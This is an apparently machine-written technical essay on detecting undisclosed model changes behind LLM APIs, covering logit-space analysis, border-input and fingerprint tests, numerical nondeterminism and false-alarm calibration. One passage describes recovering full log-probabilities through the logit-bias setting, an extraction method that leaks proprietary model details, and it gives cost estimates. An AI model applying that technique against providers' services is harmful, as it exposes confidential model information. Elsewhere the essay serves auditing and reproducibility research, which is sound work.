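*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proposes a way to find out what kind of update a provider has made. The method uses the formula for the logits, $z = Wr$, where $W$ is the output layer and $r$ is the last hidden state. If, for example, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $r$ has 4,096 numbers, the logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, which $W$ determines.

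In a model with three tokens and a hidden state of one number, $W$ might be $(1, 2, 3)$. Every possible list of logits is then a multiple of $(1, 2, 3)$. If a prompt used to give $(2, 4, 6)$ and now gives $(5, 10, 15)$, something before the output layer has changed. If it now gives $(2, 4, 7)$, the output layer must have changed, because no hidden state could have produced those logits with the old $W$.

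Finlayson and colleagues use this to interpret updates:

| Logits for a fixed prompt | Set of possible logits | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt or partial fine-tuning |
| Different | Changed in a few directions | LoRA |
| Different | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

An embedding probe could help with the second row. If the tester sends it without a template, it would miss a new hidden prompt but could detect fine-tuned layers.

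The evidence for the table is uneven. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and showed that it fitted that checkpoint's set of possible logits but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. They proposed the LoRA test but left an efficient algorithm to future work. The test requires the LoRA update to include the output layer. Developers often apply LoRA only to earlier layers, and such an update would fall in the table's second row.

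The method needs log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which services don't normally return. Finlayson and colleagues recovered them with logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise the logits of chosen tokens. The customer raises a few tokens at a time so that they appear in the short list of log-probabilities the service returns, then subtracts the effect of the bias. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that mapping the full set of possible logits would cost between $410 and $2,724, depending on the algorithm, or $16,384 if the service returned no log-probabilities.

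Several major providers removed or restricted logit bias after researchers demonstrated this kind of extraction, according to Cai and colleagues. An ordinary customer therefore may not have the necessary access.

### Rare triggers and changes late in an answer

Some changes affect only a small share of requests, and a probe can pass through every part of the service without triggering them. If a change affects a share $s$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ different prompts include at least one affected prompt is

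$$1 - (1-s)^n,$$

assuming that the tester draws them at random from the same kind of traffic. If $s$ is 0.1%, five prompts give a 0.5% chance and 100 prompts give 9.5%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Sending the same five prompts every hour for a year doesn't raise the chance at all, unless the trigger depends on something other than the prompt.

ESF and RESF detected backdoors in model weights without using the trigger, because the training that installed the backdoor also changed the model's responses to other inputs. A rule applied outside the model doesn't change responses to other inputs. For example, if a provider sends only prompts longer than 10,000 tokens to a compressed model, a one-word probe will always reach the original model.

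A one-token test can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. The model calculates its first output token from the prompt alone. To calculate later tokens faster, servers usually store and reuse intermediate results. If a provider starts compressing those stored results, the resulting errors may become noticeable only in a long answer.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain rare sampling errors. If a fault inserts a wrong character at one token in 10,000, B3IT's 15 tokens have a 0.15% chance of including one. Model Equality Testing's 250 answers of 50 tokens each have a 71% chance, but the test still might not raise an alarm, since one wrong token in 12,500 hardly changes the average number of matches. A tester would do better to look directly for characters that don't belong.

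No published experiment seems to have isolated either problem by changing a model's behaviour only on a trigger or only after a certain number of output tokens. Chauvin and colleagues leave a theory of longer sequences to future work, and their TinyChange benchmark doesn't test changes limited to rare inputs. They do point out that when a model returns its reasoning, B3IT could compare words after the first without extra requests, because the customer has already paid for all of the reasoning.

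## When does an alarm mean that the model has changed?

An alarm shows that an endpoint's new answers differ from the stored ones by more than some threshold. A change to the weights can cause this, but so can random sampling, other customers' traffic, new hardware or new settings. A probe that is very sensitive to small changes in the weights tends to be very sensitive to some of these other causes as well.

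### Why unchanged weights can give different answers

Chauvin and colleagues divide this variation into intentional and unintentional kinds. The intentional kind is the random draw of each token, which a tester can avoid by reading log-probabilities or reduce by lowering the temperature. The unintentional kind comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which affects the logits themselves.

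Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a program adds 16, 0.05 and 0.05 in bfloat16, which stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If it starts with the 16, it rounds 16.05 to 16, and adding the second 0.05 gives 16 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.1, and 16.1 rounds to 16.125. Servers usually keep more digits while they add, so the typical error is smaller, but a language model does billions of additions for each token.

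The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and it may split up its sums differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 40. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that changes in batch size explain why the same chip gives different results for the same request. Their proposed fix is to use calculation routines that give each request the same result whatever the batch size.

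The hardware and software that run a model also affect its results. Results repeat on one platform but differ between platforms, and *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025), which Chauvin and colleagues also cite, uses these differences to identify the hardware and software that a known model is running on.

| Cause | Pattern in the answers | What the tester can do |
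|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Varies with every request | Take more samples |
| Batch size | Varies with traffic | Spread the samples over a day or more |
| New hardware or serving software | Lasting shift | Ask the provider, or compare with other endpoints |
| New default temperature or sampling limits | Lasting shift | Set these explicitly in each request |

More samples can average out the first two causes but not a lasting shift. Whether an alarm after a hardware move is false depends on the tester's purpose. An owner who suspects tampering would call it a false alarm, but a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment might not. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count hardware moves as changes, and their method can't distinguish them from updates to the model.

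One of the 37 suspected changes probably did not change the model's weights. On an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. The test would have reacted strongly because it matches tokens by their text. If a token's text changes, the test treats the old token as missing and gives it the lowest log-probability on the list, even if the model's probabilities are identical.

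### How noise creates ties and limits their use

Rounding and variation between requests cause false alarms, but they also help create the ties that B3IT depends on. By a rough calculation, rounding alone could produce enough ties. Suppose the gap between the top two logits is spread evenly from 0 to 4 across prompts, and the server rounds logits to steps of 0.125. Two logits separated by a gap $g$ smaller than one step round to the same number with probability $1 - g/0.125$, so about 1.6% of all prompts would give exact ties. In the laboratory, between 0.5% and 5.9% of prompts were border inputs, depending on the model.

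At temperature zero, a tie shows up only if the server's arithmetic varies, for example with batch size. If providers adopted Thinking Machines Lab's fix for this variation, log-probability tests would be much less noisy, but B3IT might stop finding border inputs at temperature zero and need a slightly higher temperature.

Noise also limits how small a change a tie can reveal. Suppose that two tokens are tied on average, but noise shifts the gap between their logits by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each request. A change to the model then moves the average gap by $\delta$ in favour of the first token. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the first token with probability

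$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used earlier. For a change of 0.05, this is 99.4% if $\sigma$ is 0.02, but only 60% if $\sigma$ is 0.2. In the second case the tester would need about 270 independent draws to catch the change 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. Lowering the temperature further wouldn't help, because the noise has taken over its role.

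A more sensitive probe may not help either. A rounding error disturbs the model's calculations much as a small change to its weights does. If a probe's logit gap moves twice as far in response to both, $\delta$ and $\sigma$ double and $P$ stays the same. A better probe responds more to changes in the weights than to rounding, but neither the search for border inputs nor the objectives of ESF and RESF select for this.

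### Three draws from an even tie

Even without numerical noise, random sampling can make an unchanged model look different. If a B3IT prompt has two equally likely first tokens, three draws all give the same token a quarter of the time.

B3IT's simpler rule, which raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two sets of answers, would treat each of these cases as a change. To limit its false alarm rate, Chauvin and colleagues start from the chance that $n$ answers to a prompt leave out at least one of its $k$ equally likely tokens. This is at most

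$$m(n) = k\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n}.$$

The false alarm rate for one prompt is then at most the sum of two $m(n)$ terms, one with $n$ as the number of stored answers and the other with $n$ as the number of new ones. With two tokens, 50 stored answers add almost nothing and three new ones add 25%. With five prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require eight new answers per prompt, or 40 requests per test instead of 15.

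Their experiments avoided this problem by averaging the distance over the five prompts. If the stored answers are split evenly, three new answers have a distance of 0.5 when they are all the same and about 0.17 otherwise. The average therefore depends only on how many prompts gave three identical answers. All five do so with probability $(1/4)^5$, or once in 1,024 tests. The table shows the results for lower thresholds and how often the test would detect a change that breaks three of the five ties.

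| Alarm if this many prompts give a single token | False alarm rate | Detection rate, three ties broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 76.3% | 100% |
| 2 or more | 36.7% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 10.4% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| All 5 | 0.1% | 6.3% |

A change that breaks all five ties would trigger an alarm at every threshold.

These false alarm rates assume that the 15 answers are independent, but at a temperature of zero they may not be, because the variation then comes from the server. Suppose that in 5% of tests the server has so little traffic that it processes every request alone and repeats the same arithmetic. Each prompt would give the same answer three times, and all five prompts would appear to have lost their ties. The false alarm rate at the strictest threshold would be about 5.1% instead of 0.1%. Sending the 15 requests at different times of day would reduce this risk.

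Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is high for a test that runs every hour. It would produce 8 or 9 false alarms a year, but Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If each of those was real and caused one alarm, only about one alarm in 11 would come from a real change. A simple remedy is to repeat the test after every alarm. Two independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in 120 years, whereas a lasting change would trigger both alarms.

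### False alarms with optimised probes

Bai and colleagues measured ESF's false alarms on Qwen-2.5-0.5B with four sampling settings. ESF raises an alarm if the first token is not among the 50 tokens that the owner stored. The service sampled from at most $K$ tokens, or from fewer if the most likely ones made up a certain share of the probability.

| Most tokens allowed ($K$) | Share of probability | False alarms, one fingerprint | False alarms, five fingerprints |
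|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 11.2% | 2.8% |

The zeros follow from the design, because $K$ is no larger than the stored set. They are little evidence about the effect of numerical noise. On a different server, rounding could swap the tokens ranked 50th and 51st. Neither this study nor the one on RESF appears to have tested unchanged models on different hardware or alongside other customers' requests.

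The last row contains a contradiction. Bai and colleagues state that with several fingerprints, the test flags the model if any one of them detects a change, so adding fingerprints cannot lower the false alarm rate. They choose the first of the five at random, so the set's false alarm rate should be at least that of a single random fingerprint, which is 11.2%. If false alarms were independent across the five, the rate would be about 45%.

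The appendix does not resolve this either. It attributes the false alarms to the service sampling more widely than the owner allowed for, then repeats the 2.8% figure. A different rule, such as requiring three alarms out of five, could explain the fall, but it would not fit the detection rates. In the same setting, one fingerprint detected 47.8% of copies with a backdoor in the last three layers, and five detected 96.8%. Five independent fingerprints would detect about 96% if any one of them could raise the alarm, but only 46% if it took three. The 2.8% figure may therefore be a mistake, and an owner who expects looser sampling should store more than 50 tokens instead of relying on it.

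RESF allows a false alarm rate of 1% for its check on unexpected tokens and 5% for its check on the distribution. Hu and colleagues report measured rates well below the combined 6%, between 0.24% and 1.52% with one fingerprint, depending on the model, and between 0.01% and 0.54% with five.

The false alarm rate also depends on temperature. With fingerprints recorded at a temperature of 0.7, the rate was 0.03% when the unchanged model ran at 0.1 and 2.12% when it ran at 1. A higher temperature gives more probability to tokens that were too rare to record. For example, if the top token has a probability of 99% at 0.7 and two unrecorded tokens share the other 1% equally, their combined probability rises to 4.7% at a temperature of 1. The statistical check can't correct for this because it allows only for temperatures lower than the recorded one.

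Hu and colleagues' theoretical limit on how often an unchanged model gives anything but its top token is $H/\log|V|$, the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. An even tie breaks this limit, and so do less balanced answers. With two tokens at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a vocabulary of 150,000, the limit is

$$\frac{H}{\log|V|} = \frac{-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1}{\log 150{,}000} = \frac{0.325}{11.9} \approx 2.7\%.$$

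The true chance is 10%.

The proof uses the wrong worst case. For a given entropy, the top token is most likely, not least likely as the proof assumes, when the other tokens share the remaining probability equally, because spreading that probability over many tokens adds a lot of entropy. At an entropy of 0.325 nats, an equal split leaves only about 1.9% for the other tokens combined, compared with 10% when there is just one alternative. A correct upper limit on their combined probability is half the entropy in bits, which gives 23% in this example and exactly 50% when two tokens are tied.

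RESF's measured false alarm rates don't depend on this limit, because its test stores every token with a probability above 1% and would accept the second token as normal. The mistake would matter for a simpler test that stored only the top token. With hourly checks, its designer would expect about 240 false alarms a year and get about 880.

### Changes that don't matter to users

A true alarm can still be unimportant. B3IT can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which barely changes the weights. TinyChange doesn't measure whether its altered models are any worse at their tasks, but one step on an ordinary conversation is unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

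A small change in a model can affect a probe much more than an ordinary prompt. Suppose that a change moves the gap between the top two logits by 0.05. At a temperature of 0.01, a probe with an exact tie goes from 50–50 to more than 99% for one token. On a customer's prompt where the top token leads by 1, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 goes from 73.1% to 74.1%. At a low temperature, the customer would see no change.

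A detected change is probably least likely to matter when the test inputs are unlike real text. Models are trained to predict real text, and an update that damaged their answers to it would usually show up in the developer's own tests. Training and testing do little to constrain answers to gibberish, so an update can change those answers greatly without anyone noticing or caring. ESF's search produces inputs of this kind and keeps only the most sensitive fifth. Because these inputs are selected for sensitivity, a tester can't use them to estimate how much ordinary answers have changed.

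This problem may be worse for embedding probes, since no customer can type them. A probe made from the stored embeddings of an ordinary question, though, would be as relevant as the question itself, so the problem comes from optimising the probe and not from using vectors. B3IT's prompts are real tokens, but few customers send a single word fragment or care whether the answer begins with "Hello" or "It".

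Chauvin and colleagues take the stricter view that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because it could affect the reliability of applications or the reproducibility of research. The effect of small changes on long answers partly supports this view. If 1% of the positions in a 500-token answer are close to a tie, a small change could alter the token chosen at about five positions, and each different token can change the wording that follows. The new answer may be just as good, but a researcher will not be able to reproduce the original word for word.

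### Calibrating a test

A tester can learn an endpoint's normal variation by running the test many times before relying on it. Suppose that the tester compares the endpoint with itself $N$ times and sets the threshold at the highest score. If nothing changes, and the next comparison is no different in kind from the earlier ones, it will exceed the threshold with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

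A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 therefore requires a baseline of 999 comparisons. For B3IT this is about 15,000 requests, or 25 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. Time is a bigger constraint, because at one comparison an hour the baseline takes almost six weeks. At 0.86 changes a year, there is about a 9% chance that the endpoint changes before the baseline is finished. Collecting the baseline in one afternoon would avoid this risk but would miss the effects of traffic varying over the day.

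The usual permutation test still needs a baseline, because it assumes that old and new answers are interchangeable if the model hasn't changed. If ten old answers came from one type of chip and ten new ones from another, the test could give very strong evidence of a change even if the weights were identical.

For their four months of monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used a rule based on each endpoint's own history:

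1. They compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them, so each group covered a full day of busy and quiet hours.
2. They calculated the average and standard deviation of this score over a window of 100 tests.
3. They reported a change if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above the average and also greater than 1.

The second condition in step 3 excludes many small changes. A score of 1 means the tokens' log-probabilities moved by an average of 1, equivalent to multiplying or dividing each probability by about 2.7. The rule is therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory test that detected a single step of fine-tuning. But it seems to produce few false alarms, since it raised no alarms on 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years, or roughly 60,000 hourly comparisons. For smaller changes, Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying a CUSUM chart, which adds up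 deviations over time so that a slight but lasting shift eventually triggers an alarm.

Control endpoints help locate the cause of an alarm. If a tester monitors several providers through one gateway and all of them appear to change in the same hour, the likely cause is the gateway or the tester's own software. If two endpoints that should share a model change together, a model update is more plausible. Two of the 37 suspected changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoints for the same model. Each control needs its own border inputs, since most don't carry over. For open models, a tester can also use a local copy as a control. Chauvin and colleagues describe Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which compares an endpoint's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. This removes sampling noise and leaves mainly numerical noise.

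To find out whether a change matters, the tester needs a second test on ordinary tasks. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running a cheap, sensitive test all the time and investigating more fully after each alarm. The tester should save answers to the ordinary tasks at the reference stage, because the old model may no longer be available after the alarm.

The second test has to be fairly large. Suppose a model used to answer 80% of a customer's questions correctly. To detect a drop to 75% four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate, the tester needs about 860 questions before the change and another 860 after it. Detecting a drop to 78% takes about 5,100 each time. Using the same questions in both rounds reduces these numbers, because it removes the variation in difficulty. If the second test finds no difference, the tester can conclude only that any loss on those tasks is probably smaller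 than the test could detect.
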